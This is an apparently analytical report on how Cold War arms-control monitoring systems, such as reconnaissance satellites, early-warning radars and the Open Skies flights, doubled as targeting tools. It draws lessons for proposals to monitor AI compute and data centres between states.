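# How monitoring systems become weapons systems, and what that means for monitoring AI

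## What monitoring and targeting have in common

Monitoring systems are the satellites, radars, sensors and inspection teams that states use to watch one another's weapons. Arms control depends on them, because few governments will limit their own forces without a way to check that the other side is doing the same. Militaries can also use them to find targets. The same photograph of a missile silo can help a government check compliance with a treaty and direct bombers to the silo.

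During the Cold War, the United States used photographs from two satellite systems, Gambit and Hexagon, for both monitoring and targeting the Soviet Union. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012), a history published by the agency that ran the satellites, describes how Hexagon searched wide areas for new missile sites and Gambit then photographed chosen sites in detail. With the pictures, US officials could count Soviet missile sites and confirm that the Soviet Union was dismantling missiles prohibited by treaty. Analysts could also judge how much blast a silo would withstand, known as its "hardness", which matters a great deal for choosing a warhead but little for counting launchers.

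For most of Hexagon's life, its main cameras found the silo and a separate mapping camera, which flew from 1973 to 1980, supplied the accurate coordinates. Users of the mapping film worked out more than 70,000 target positions. On the last three successful missions, a new star-sighting system made the main photographs accurate enough for mapping, so the separate camera was no longer needed.

### Monitoring, verification and dual use

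Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) treats this judgement as political rather than technical, because sensors and analysts can reduce uncertainty, but political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters.

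National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which it can use to verify a treaty without entering the other side's territory. The phrase entered arms control with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls it a euphemism, since the main instruments were spy satellites that neither the American nor the Soviet government discussed in public. None of the treaties that used the phrase defined it, according to *Verification* (1985), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The treaties did forbid each party to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. American officials preferred not to list the protected systems, because a full list would have revealed secrets and a partial one might have left some systems unprotected.

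The vagueness left a disagreement unresolved. Soviet writers held that satellite observation was lawful when it checked a treaty and unlawful when it gathered military intelligence. SIPRI doubted that anyone could tell the two apart in practice, and noted that satellite photographs and intercepted signals were the most important sources for American target planning.

Equipment or information is dual-use when it serves two purposes, usually one civilian and one military. A monitoring system's two purposes are checking an agreement and preparing an attack. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) points out that to verify that a state has not deployed a weapon at its bases, the monitor must know where the bases are, and a list of bases is also a list of targets. Better technology cannot remove this problem, which is part of what Vaynman calls the transparency-security trade-off.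 Collateral information, which is whatever a monitor learns beyond what it came to check, is easier to limit. For example, an inspector who comes to count missiles may notice how the guards change shifts, but better-designed equipment or procedures can keep some of that out of view.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces break an attack into steps. U.S. joint doctrine lists six (Department of Defense, 2018), and verification overlaps with several of them.

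| Step | What happens | Does a verification system already do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors first detect something that might be a target | Yes. Hexagon's search for new missile sites is an example |
| Fix | Sensors confirm what the object is and locate it accurately enough for a weapon | It often identifies the object; its location data may be too coarse |
| Track | Sensors keep watching until the attack has had its effect | Only if the data arrives quickly |
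| Target | Commanders check the target against the law of war and their own rules, choose a weapon, estimate unintended damage and approve the strike | No, though its data can inform the choice of weapon |
| Engage | Commanders send the order and the chosen unit attacks | No |
| Assess | Sensors check what the attack did | Yes, in effect. Confirming that a state has demolished a silo takes much the same observation |

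Precision matters in the "fix" step. Under the 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides gave each other the coordinates of their missile silos. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* sets the precision of silo coordinates at the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so rounding can put a silo's listed position about 900 metres too far north or south. Verification can work despite that error, because an inspector only needs to match a silo to an entry in a list, but the error is too large for aiming at a hardened concrete structure. The rounding protected little here, because each side could measure the same silos from orbit.

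Speed matters for the "track" step. The first American photographic satellites stayed up for about a day before an aircraft caught the film, and transport and processing could take several more days. Hexagon later sent down roughly one capsule a week. Film photographs were therefore far more useful against fixed targets, such as silos, than against mobile ones, such as missiles on trucks, which might have moved by the time the pictures reached Washington. Satellites that transmit images by radio and drones that send live video do not have this limit.

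### Four routes from monitoring to attack

Conversion here means using a monitoring system, its data or its access for attack, whether the change is gradual or made in a single decision. It can happen in four ways. These categories are provisional and meant for comparing the cases in this report, and some cases fit more than one.

- Arming the platform. A state puts weapons on the machine that was doing the watching, as the United States did with the Predator reconnaissance drone in 2001.
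- Reusing the data. The sensor stays as it was and its product goes to a new user, as when Hexagon's mapping film supplied positions for American targeting.
- Misusing the access. People admitted to check one thing collect information on another. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both governments quietly tolerated.
- Misusing an exemption granted to monitors. A treaty restricts a technology but excuses equipment used for verification, and a state shelters a military system under the excuse. The ABM Treaty's limits on large radars carried an exception of this kind.

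According to Department of Defense doctrine, when the system that detects a target can also attack it, the find and fix steps may happen almost together and the later steps may need much less coordination and approval. When the sensor and the weapon are separate, somebody has to pass information from one to the other, and that person has a chance to ask questions.

The exemption route is hard to close for a different reason, which American officials ran into in 1969. They were considering a ban on testing missiles that carry several warheads, each released separately in space. American reconnaissance satellites also released several film capsules in space, so the ban would have needed an exception for them. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office reviewed what an outside observer could measure, including the objects' weight, atmospheric drag, and time and place of release.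 According to The Space Review, he concluded that none of these measurements distinguished film capsules from warheads reliably enough for a verifiable ban.

Reusing data or misusing access can fall short of an attack. An inspector who takes notes on a base's defences is spying but not yet attacking. Whether the spying becomes part of an attack depends on who receives the notes and what they do with them, which is often the hardest thing to establish afterwards.

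### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, adds the condition that at least one participant must believe the conflict has crossed a significant threshold. A single strike on a new kind of target may therefore count as escalation even when more bombing of the same kind might not.

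A combatant escalates deliberately when it knowingly raises the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. It escalates inadvertently when it intentionally does something that the enemy unexpectedly sees as escalation. RAND treats accidents, such as bombing the wrong building, separately. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the combatant does not realize it is escalating.

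Monitoring systems that also serve another purpose make inadvertent escalation more likely. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, points out that until the mid-1980s American early-warning satellites were used only to detect launches of nuclear-armed missiles. They now support non-nuclear operations as well. An enemy might attack a satellite to weaken those operations, and Washington might interpret the loss of early warning as the start of a nuclear strike.

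### Compute, AI chips and data centres

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In a training run, computers set those numbers by processing huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. This takes weeks or months for the largest models. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it is measured in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations. AI chips perform many simple calculations at once, and a large training run links thousands of them together. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about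 81,000 H100s (a chip made by the American company Nvidia), has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost $6.4 billion.

People who want limits on advanced AI, or at least some warning of what a rival is building, propose monitoring compute because much else about AI is hard to see. A finished model is a file that its holder can copy, and a better training method may be known to only a few people. A big training run needs chips, electricity and coordination before the model exists, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event". The paper considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are being used. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise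 its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings serve its military or intelligence agencies. Some information can be collected without an agreement. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, for example, rest partly on satellite images, and an image that helps an analyst estimate a data centre's computing power also shows its location.

### What to ask of each case

The phrase "monitoring systems become weapons systems" suggests a drift from watching to attacking. Determining whether that happened means asking, in each case, whether anyone converted the system, who did it, and what would have stopped them.

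Gambit was a military intelligence satellite first, and verification was an added use. The United States began flying it in 1963, nine years before the 1972 agreements created a treaty to verify, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Washington and Moscow would run such systems even with no treaty in force. Verification had a larger role in Hexagon's history. The Nixon administration cancelled Hexagon in the spring of 1969 to save money, then reversed the decision after intelligence officials argued, among other things, that the American negotiating proposals assumed its photographs would be available. Nobody converted Hexagon for targeting, but arms control helped to save a satellite whose film later supplied target positions.

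In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, suggested an openly acknowledged satellite built only to check a treaty. The government did not take up the idea. It would probably have done less to stop the double use than it seems, because the secret satellites would have kept flying and the military would still have had its photographs. At most, it would have kept data gathered for the treaty separate from data for war plans.

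## Satellites that counted missiles and chose targets, 1960–1991

CORONA was the first satellite programme to photograph the Soviet Union. The United States launched CORONA satellites from 1959 to 1972 and recovered the first film in August 1960, when American officials had almost no other way to see Soviet weapons. U-2 spy planes had made 24 flights over Soviet territory, but the flights stopped after Soviet air defences shot down a plane on 1 May 1960.

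### How CORONA worked

CORONA took its pictures on film, which had to be brought down from orbit. *A Tribute to the People of the Air Force Satellite Control Facility* (Steury, 2007) describes the recovery. The satellite tilted 60 degrees downwards and ejected the film in a capsule. Small rockets spun the capsule to steady it, another rocket slowed it until it fell out of orbit, and a parachute opened. Near Hawaii, an aircraft trailing a hook caught the capsule in mid-air. A fault at any stage usually meant losing the film, and the programme failed a dozen times before it worked. In all, 95 of 121 satellites succeeded.

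The government could not hide the launches, so it presented them as a scientific programme called Discoverer. Declassified records in CIA (1995) show that planners scheduled flights carrying mice and a primate to make the story believable.

The first successful mission photographed about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights combined. Analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites. The smallest objects they could make out were about 40 feet (12 metres) across, enough to find a runway but not to learn much about the aircraft parked on it. By the end of the programme, that limit had fallen to about 6 feet. From 1962, two cameras photographed each place from different angles, which gave analysts a three-dimensional view.

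### Counting and targeting from the first film

The "List of Highest Priority Targets, USSR" from August 1960 names places to photograph, not to attack. Most of its 32 entries concern places where analysts hoped to find missiles, bombers or nuclear plants, and many are stretches of railway that they suspected of serving missile sites. The list also shows how little the Americans knew at the time.

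Other records from the same weeks do concern attack. On 18 August 1960, the day the first successful satellite went up, Colonel James Mahon of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to the committee that chose what the satellites would photograph. He said it was critical both to assess the Soviet threat and to measure exact positions on the ground "to ensure effectiveness of weapons systems", as quoted in The Space Review's *Mapping the dark side of the world (part 1)*.

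The Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, was among the first organisations to receive the film. It had been planning nuclear attacks for years without satellites. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) listed destroying the Soviet bloc's air power as the command's first task in a general war. In the same month as the first film, the Eisenhower administration set up a joint staff at the command's headquarters in Omaha to merge the armed services' separate plans into one national list of nuclear targets. The staff finished its first list that December. It is unclear how much the new pictures changed that list, but according to the CIA collection, the command's planners later used CORONA's locations of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles to choose bomber routes into and out of the Soviet Union.

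Planners also needed better maps. By the late 1950s, according to The Space Review, American specialists knew the positions of most Soviet targets only to within two or three miles. If this error is independent of the missile's own, the typical miss is roughly the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares. For example, if a missile strays by one mile and its target's listed position is wrong by two and a half, the typical miss is about 2.7 miles, and perfect guidance would reduce it only to 2.5. A missile that missed by this much could destroy a large city but was close to useless against a military site.

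ARGON, a mapping satellite that shared CORONA's capsule and secrecy, was meant to fix this. Its main camera kept the distances between points in each picture accurate, while a second camera photographed the stars at the same instant so that map-makers could calculate where the first was pointing. The main camera could not show anything smaller than about 137 metres, so it was no help in counting missiles. Six of ARGON's 12 flights between 1961 and 1964 succeeded. The CIA editors thought the results mediocre, and an improved CORONA later took over most of the military's mapping.

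The military purpose predates all of these flights. CORONA began as part of the Air Force's Weapon System 117L programme, and the Air Force expected to hand the programme's later, more advanced satellites to the Strategic Air Command. As early as 1946, a study by RAND, then an Air Force contractor, had suggested using a satellite to look for craters left by American bombs.

Using the satellites for verification came later. CORONA had been returning film for almost two years when Nitze, Charyk and colleagues (1962), in *Report by the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy*, told President Kennedy that the satellites would remain necessary for information about Soviet "activities, capabilities, and targets". They recommended only further study of the satellites' possible role in disarmament inspection.

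So the satellites were used for both monitoring and targeting from the start in 1960, and verification was added later, as it was with Gambit. The question is how a targeting system became respectable enough for a treaty to protect it.

### The missile gap and the first-strike question

The best argument that the satellites made war less likely is that they undercut the "missile gap", the widespread American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces the belief to comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to build with the number it expected the Soviet Union to have. Steury reports that intelligence estimates in 1959 and 1960 ran as high as 300 operational Soviet missiles. CORONA's pictures brought the estimate down to 25 in 1961 and to four within another year.

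Kenneth Greer, who wrote the internal history in the CIA collection, argued that without such intelligence the United States would have spent more on defence and a president might have been pushed into a world war. Greer was writing for the agency that helped run CORONA, and his claim about war is impossible to test. The pictures do seem to have removed one bad reason for panic, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap did not exist, which weakens his claim about spending.

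The same pictures also told Washington that the Soviet long-range missile force was tiny, and where it was. A force like that is a tempting target for counterforce, meaning attack on an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. In September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote a paper outlining a surprise nuclear strike on a limited number of Soviet bomber and missile bases. Kennedy did not adopt it. But the paper shows that people close to the president considered a disarming attack in the same month that intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet missiles. (Kaysen was also one of the advisers whom the 1962 satellite committee consulted.)

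The knowledge may have alarmed Moscow too. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American nuclear forces were stronger than the Soviet Union's. Some historians think this exposure helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

The satellites probably made a first strike more feasible in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union had a handful of exposed launch pads. This advantage shrank as the Soviets built hundreds of hardened silos and put missiles on submarines, which satellite cameras could not track under water. By 1972 neither side could expect to find and destroy all of the other's weapons, which made it much easier for each to tolerate the other's satellites.

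### The bargain of 1972

The Soviet Union at first tried to stop satellite reconnaissance. A declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran the American satellites, records several private Soviet protests in 1961 and early 1962. Soviet diplomats also proposed a ban at the United Nations.

The American reply was partly a matter of vocabulary. Nitze and colleagues conceded in their secret report that the programme was "clearly military", but advised officials to avoid the word "reconnaissance" in public and to speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. They suggested occasionally calling weather satellites "photographic" as well, so that the public would get used to the idea. Their legal case was that a satellite in space, which belongs to nobody, may look at the ground just as a ship in international waters may look at a foreign coast. They added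 that an *unarmed* satellite could not reasonably count as a threat or a use of force, an argument that left out how its photographs were used.

The committee also wanted other countries to regard peacetime interference with any spacecraft as illegal, but it advised the government not to draw attention to American work on anti-satellite weapons.

Soviet objections were harder to sustain after the Soviet Union began operating its own camera satellites in 1962. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* presents the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as another trade, in which the United States accepted obligations, such as liability for damage, in return for the legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries without their permission. By late 1970, American officials following the arms talks were reporting a Soviet "desire to protect their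 own satellite capability", according to The Space Review.

The two governments signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972. Article XII of the ABM Treaty bans deliberate concealment and interference with national technical means, but it protects those means only when a government uses them in ways consistent with international law. The Interim Agreement contained matching promises. The ABM Treaty also set up a joint commission to handle questions about compliance, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks.

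Nothing in Article XII limits what else a government may do with the pictures. American officials had wanted to put on record that the article would not require changes to current operating practices. Soviet negotiators first agreed not to respond to such a statement, then said in February 1972 that they would reply that the article was adequate as it stood. The Joint Chiefs wanted a shared statement that existing practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA preferred no formal statement. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, worried that without a formal statement the Soviet Union might challenge the satellites later.

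The two governments protected each other's satellites, even though these helped the other side aim its weapons, because each wanted to keep its own. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, and satellites allowed an agreement without them. Nobody could have checked a ban on using satellites for targeting, because treaty analysts and bomber planners could use the same film. The satellites would also have kept flying without a treaty. Coyle wrote in 1972 that American collection would mainly follow threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not".

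The United States also used its satellites to monitor wars and agreements between other countries. In June 1967, CORONA photographs allowed American analysts to count the aircraft that Israel had destroyed on the ground in Egypt, Syria and Jordan. This was the "assess" step of the targeting cycle, although the United States was not fighting in the war. In 1970, it used another CORONA mission to check whether Israel and Egypt were keeping a ceasefire along the Suez Canal.

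### Inspector satellites

The promise not to interfere mattered because both countries had worked on ways to reach each other's satellites. In the early 1960s the US Air Force was developing SAINT, a spacecraft that would approach an unknown satellite and examine it with a television camera and other sensors. A craft that can enter an orbit close to a satellite's, find the satellite and fly up to it can also ram it or carry an explosive to it. The Air Force hoped to add a means of disabling hostile satellites later, but the government approved only inspection. The Air Force cancelled SAINT in December 1962, before it had flown.

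The Soviet Union built a "co-orbital" interceptor, a weapon that entered an orbit close to its target's and exploded when it came near, spraying fragments. It needed less precise maneuvering than an inspection satellite, which must slow down and stay alongside its target to see anything useful. The Soviet military first tested the interceptor against a target in space in 1968.

More tests followed in October 1970, during the arms talks. News of them leaked, and French newspapers reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no sign that this was true, but according to The Space Review, the reports made NATO governments worry that the coming agreement might not specifically ban interference. The Soviet Union stopped testing after 1971 and resumed in 1976. It remained disputed whether building such a weapon without using it broke the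 1972 promise. An inspector satellite is even more ambiguous, because when it comes within a few metres of another satellite it could be inspecting it or starting an attack, and the target's owner may not know which until it is over.

### From Washington to field commanders

For most of the 1960s and 1970s, satellite pictures arrived too slowly and were too secret for soldiers in the field to use. Speed stopped being an obstacle in January 1977, when, as Steury records, the United States declared operational a satellite that captured images electronically instead of on film and could send them to the ground by radio.

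A programme called Tactical Exploitation of National Capabilities, or TENCAP, dealt with the second obstacle. The Army started its version in 1973, and in 1977 Congress told each of the armed services to have one. At the time, most officers were not supposed to know that the satellites existed. TENCAP offices supplied receivers, trained staff and found ways to pass on the satellites' information without revealing too much about its source. In the report's terms this was data reuse, and Congress and the Pentagon chose it deliberately rather than drifting into it.

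President Carter publicly acknowledged the satellites in 1978, when he announced that the United States used them to verify arms control treaties. This was true, and it was the use easiest to defend in public. A year earlier, Congress had ordered the armed services to make more use of the same satellites in battle.

Missile-warning satellites were also used to find targets in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Support Program satellites, first launched in 1970, carried infrared telescopes that picked up the heat of a rocket's exhaust, mainly to warn of a Soviet nuclear attack. When Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, the satellites detected the launches, and American operators warned the people and missile-defence crews under threat. The operators also passed on estimated launch points so that aircraft could hunt the launchers.

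The warnings gave people a few minutes to take cover, but the hunt for the launchers went badly. A survey of the war commissioned by the Air Force found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The satellite could detect the missile only while its engine burned, its estimate of the launch point could be off by kilometres, and the Iraqi crew drove away soon after firing. The data was good enough to "find" a launch but too coarse to "fix" the launcher, and nothing kept "track" of it afterwards, so sending the data to a bomber crew did not by itself give them a target.

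The Global Positioning System (GPS) used the same satellites for monitoring and attack. The United States began launching its Vela satellites in 1963 to watch for nuclear tests in space and the atmosphere, which a treaty banned that year. From 1980 it added nuclear-explosion detectors to GPS satellites. Any point on Earth is in view of several GPS satellites at once, so operators can locate an explosion by comparing when its flash reaches each one. The detectors help check for secret tests in peacetime, and in a nuclear war commanders would use them to learn which of their own weapons had gone off, and where.

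The GPS satellites' main signals let a receiver calculate its position, including a receiver inside a missile. On the first night of the 1991 war, American B-52 bombers fired 35 cruise missiles that used GPS to navigate to targets in Iraq. The Pentagon had built GPS for military navigation and the explosion detectors were an addition, so this was not a test-monitoring system converted into a weapons system. Even so, an enemy trying to throw American missiles off course now has a reason to attack satellites that also watch for nuclear tests. Jamming the navigation signal near the target would leave the detectors unharmed, and it is much easier than reaching a satellite 20,000 kilometres up.

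## Treaties that limited what a sensor could do, 1972–2002

The ABM Treaty protected reconnaissance satellites without restricting how either government used the pictures. It was stricter about large radars because American and Soviet negotiators knew that a radar built to warn of a missile attack could also help shoot the missiles down. The treaty limited where new warning radars could be built, which way they could face, and how powerful other large radars could be.

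### How a warning radar can help a missile defence

An early-warning radar sends radio pulses towards the horizon and detects the echoes from missiles and warheads thousands of kilometres away. The most capable kind is the phased array, a fixed flat face holding many small antennas. Computers steer its beam by changing the timing of the signal at each antenna. According to the U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars*, this takes millionths of a second, so the radar can keep searching the sky while it tracks objects it has already found.

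A missile defence has to find incoming warheads, track each one long enough to predict its path, and steer an interceptor to a point on that path. A warning radar already does the first two jobs, because its operators want to know where the warheads will land. It can help with the third by passing its predictions to a smaller, more precise radar, which then has to search only a small patch of sky.

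How well a radar searches depends on its mean power and the area of its antenna. Suppose a radar of mean power P takes a time t to search a patch of sky with solid angle Ω. At a distance R, it spreads an energy of Pt over an area of ΩR², so each square metre of a warhead there receives Pt/ΩR². The echo weakens by a further factor of R² on the way back, and the antenna collects a share proportional to its area A. The energy received is therefore proportional to PAt/ΩR⁴. Power and area enter only as a product, so a bigger antenna can make up for a weaker transmitter. Searching the same patch of sky out to twice the distance in the same time requires sixteen times the product.

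### What the treaty allowed

The negotiators called this product a radar's "potential". In the statements that accompany the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they set a general limit of three million for phased arrays, with power in watts and area in square metres. A radar that emits 10,000 watts on average through an antenna of 300 square metres is exactly at the limit:

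10,000 × 300 = 3,000,000

The figure matched the value they assigned to the smaller of two large radars that the treaty permitted at a missile-defence site.

A limit of three million watt-square metres is low for a warning radar. *Voronezh-DM's potential* (2006), a post on the specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, gives the antenna size of the Russian Voronezh-DM as about 10 by 30 metres. The radar reportedly draws 0.7 megawatts of electricity, and it exceeds the limit if it emits more than about 1.4 per cent of that as radio waves. The older Soviet Daryal type reportedly drew 50 megawatts.

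So the treaty exempted early-warning radars from the power limit and restricted their position instead. Under Article VI, each country could build new ones only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". According to the summary published with the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), radars placed this way would not contribute to an effective defence of the interior. A coastal radar facing the sea can track approaching warheads, but it loses them once they pass behind it. It is also easier to attack than one far inland. A satellite can photograph a radar's position and direction during construction, before the radar emits any signal from which to estimate its power.

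The rule also gave each side time to react. A July 1988 White House paper, attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, describes the ban on wrongly placed radars as essential because radars take years to build. A country that wanted a nationwide defence would have to start with the radars, so its rival would have years to respond.

The power limit also exempted phased arrays "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and those "for use as national technical means of verification". Both exemptions depended on a radar's purpose rather than its location, and purpose is much harder to check.

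Soviet warning radars had overlapping purposes. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that the Soviet Union adapted its first warning radars from designs for tracking and attacking satellites, and probably built them mainly to support missile defences. If so, these radars moved from weapons work to monitoring, the reverse of a monitoring system becoming a weapon. From 1972, Soviet planners wanted the warning radars to track satellites as well.

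*Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978) recorded the two governments' shared understanding that warning, space-tracking and verification radars could all track long-range missiles in the normal course of their work. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978), from the same day, excluded all three kinds from the definition of a radar "tested in an ABM mode". This prevented a dispute each time a warning radar tracked a test missile, but it also removed one way of showing that either side had misused such a radar.

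### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1979 the Soviet government approved a Daryal radar at Yeniseysk, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, to close a gap in its coverage to the north-east. The site was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced across Soviet territory towards a coast 4,600 kilometres away. American officials first raised the radar with Moscow in July 1983.

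Soviet diplomats replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal anywhere. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published by the Office of the Historian, gives the American rebuttal in its instructions for a 1988 treaty review. The rebuttal was that the antenna pointed at the horizon, as a warning radar's must, that few satellites would cross its field of view at useful heights, and that the Soviet Union had better radars for tracking them. The radar also resembled others that Soviet officials had described as early-warning radars.

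Podvig agrees that the radar belonged to the warning network, though he thinks it would certainly have tracked satellites too. The space-tracking claim was therefore partly true. This made the exemption useful, because almost any large warning radar can do some space tracking, so its owner can claim that as its purpose.

By the end of 1986 Soviet officials had conceded among themselves that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Vitaly Katayev, an arms-control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in a note of 24 December that it "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty". He added that the Americans had heard the space-tracking explanation many times and disputed it. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published the note. Yet in July 1988 Viktor Karpov, a senior arms-control official at the Soviet Foreign Ministry, was still telling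 reporters that the station was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

The evidence that the radar was also meant to direct a missile defence is weaker. Twenty American senators argued in 1988 that it had this purpose, pointing out that it stood near important missile bases and that building it inland had reduced the warning time by at least six minutes.

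The radar's wavelength counts against them. A beam's angular width is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Podvig gives the Daryal a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiver 80 metres across, so its beam would be about 20 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. His figures for the Don-2N, the radar that directed Moscow's missile defence, imply a beam about 600 metres wide at that distance. Radars can locate an object more precisely than the width of their beam, but the Daryal was still poorly suited to steering an interceptor. It could have been used to direct better radars to a target. The official American position was closer to this than to the senators' letter, describing the station as "at least" a warning radar, with the potential to support a missile defence.

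### Baffles or demolition

The Soviet leadership first tried to bargain over the Krasnoyarsk radar. A November 1987 memorandum by six senior officials, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (published by the National Security Archive), proposed mothballing Krasnoyarsk if the United States mothballed its new phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, it proposed removing the equipment from Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

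The complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some substance, since neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising radars that had stood there before the treaty. The treaty expressly allowed each side to replace missile-defence components, but had no equivalent clause for warning radars.

At the treaty review in Geneva in August 1988, Karpov told William Burns, the chief American delegate, that Moscow knew the radar was in the wrong place, according to messages collected in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He offered to disable everything except space tracking, for example with electronic or physical baffles that restricted the angle of the beam, and said American inspectors could check. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov suggested running the station jointly.

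Burns's instructions were to seek the demolition of both main buildings and the destruction of their foundations with explosives, and to reject any proposal that only removed the equipment. Washington turned down joint operation because it would not restore the "lead time protection" that the treaty was meant to provide.

That reasoning is sound. Inspectors could have confirmed that the baffles were in place and, with regular visits, detected their removal. But if workers can take out a baffle in a few weeks, the other side gets only a few weeks' warning, whereas building a new radar would take years. A technical limit of this kind gives roughly as much warning as the time needed to undo it, and changing a software setting may take minutes. Limits on AI chips raise the same difficulty.

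The American position was also political. The Reagan administration wanted freedom to develop its own missile defences, and Burns had instructions not to accept language suggesting that the treaty was working well. A government keener to save the treaty might have accepted baffles as a first step.

The review ended without agreement. In September 1989 the Soviet Union promised to demolish the radar. The next month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters".

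The rules worked in the sense that the radar never operated. They relied on the radar's position, which anyone with satellite images could check. By April 1987, even a commercial Swedish company could supply a photograph of the site, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. The rules also relied on pressure from Washington, which refused to conclude new treaties on long-range weapons until the radar came down.

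The space-tracking exemption led to another dispute in the late 1990s, this time with Russia accusing the United States. The United States moved a powerful radar from California to Vardø in northern Norway, near the Russian border, and Norwegian officials said it would track objects in space. A Russian general quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* called it the last link in a chain of radars for an American missile defence, and complained that Washington had forced Moscow to abandon its Krasnoyarsk radar.

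The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, which freed it from the treaty's limits. It then modified its warning radars at Thule, Fylingdales and Beale in California to send tracking data to the fire-control centre for its interceptors. *Upgraded Early Warning Radar (UEWR)*, a reference page from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the upgraded radars as nearly identical to the old ones, apart from changes that include the link to the interceptors. The Space Force reports in more detail that the work replaced 80 per cent of the radar and computer subsystems and all of the software. The large structures stayed in place. The United States decided on the conversion openly, and the Soviet Union had earlier complained about two of the three sites.

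Russia also built a new warning radar at Yeniseysk, which no treaty now forbids. It began combat duty in December 2017 and, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2014), covers much the same sector as the demolished radar would have.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty let member countries photograph one another's territory from aircraft, but it limited the quality of the pictures and required members to share them. President Eisenhower had proposed a similar arrangement in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as spying. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in March 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002.

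The Open Skies Treaty allowed four kinds of sensor. Ordinary cameras and video cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, infrared sensors 50 centimetres, and imaging radar three metres. The camera limit was meant to let an analyst tell a tank from a lorry without revealing much about the tank.

Resolution depends on height as well as equipment. A camera that shows details as small as 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres will show details half that size, about 15 centimetres, from half the height. Specialists from the member countries therefore examined each aircraft and its sensors on the ground and in test flights, and certified a minimum height for each camera. Personnel from the observed country flew on every mission and could check that the crew stayed above that height. The observed country could also insist on using its own aircraft.

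The observing country had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving. The host could close off an area for flight safety, but not for national security. The host received a copy of everything the sensors recorded, so it knew exactly what its visitors had learned. Any other member could buy a copy, which let a small country without satellites see the same pictures as the United States.

Open Skies pictures, like the early satellites' film, were more useful against buildings than against mobile forces, which had three days' notice to move. The treaty capped resolution at 30 centimetres, which kept out fine technical detail but was still more than good enough to find large fixed targets such as a power station's turbine hall.

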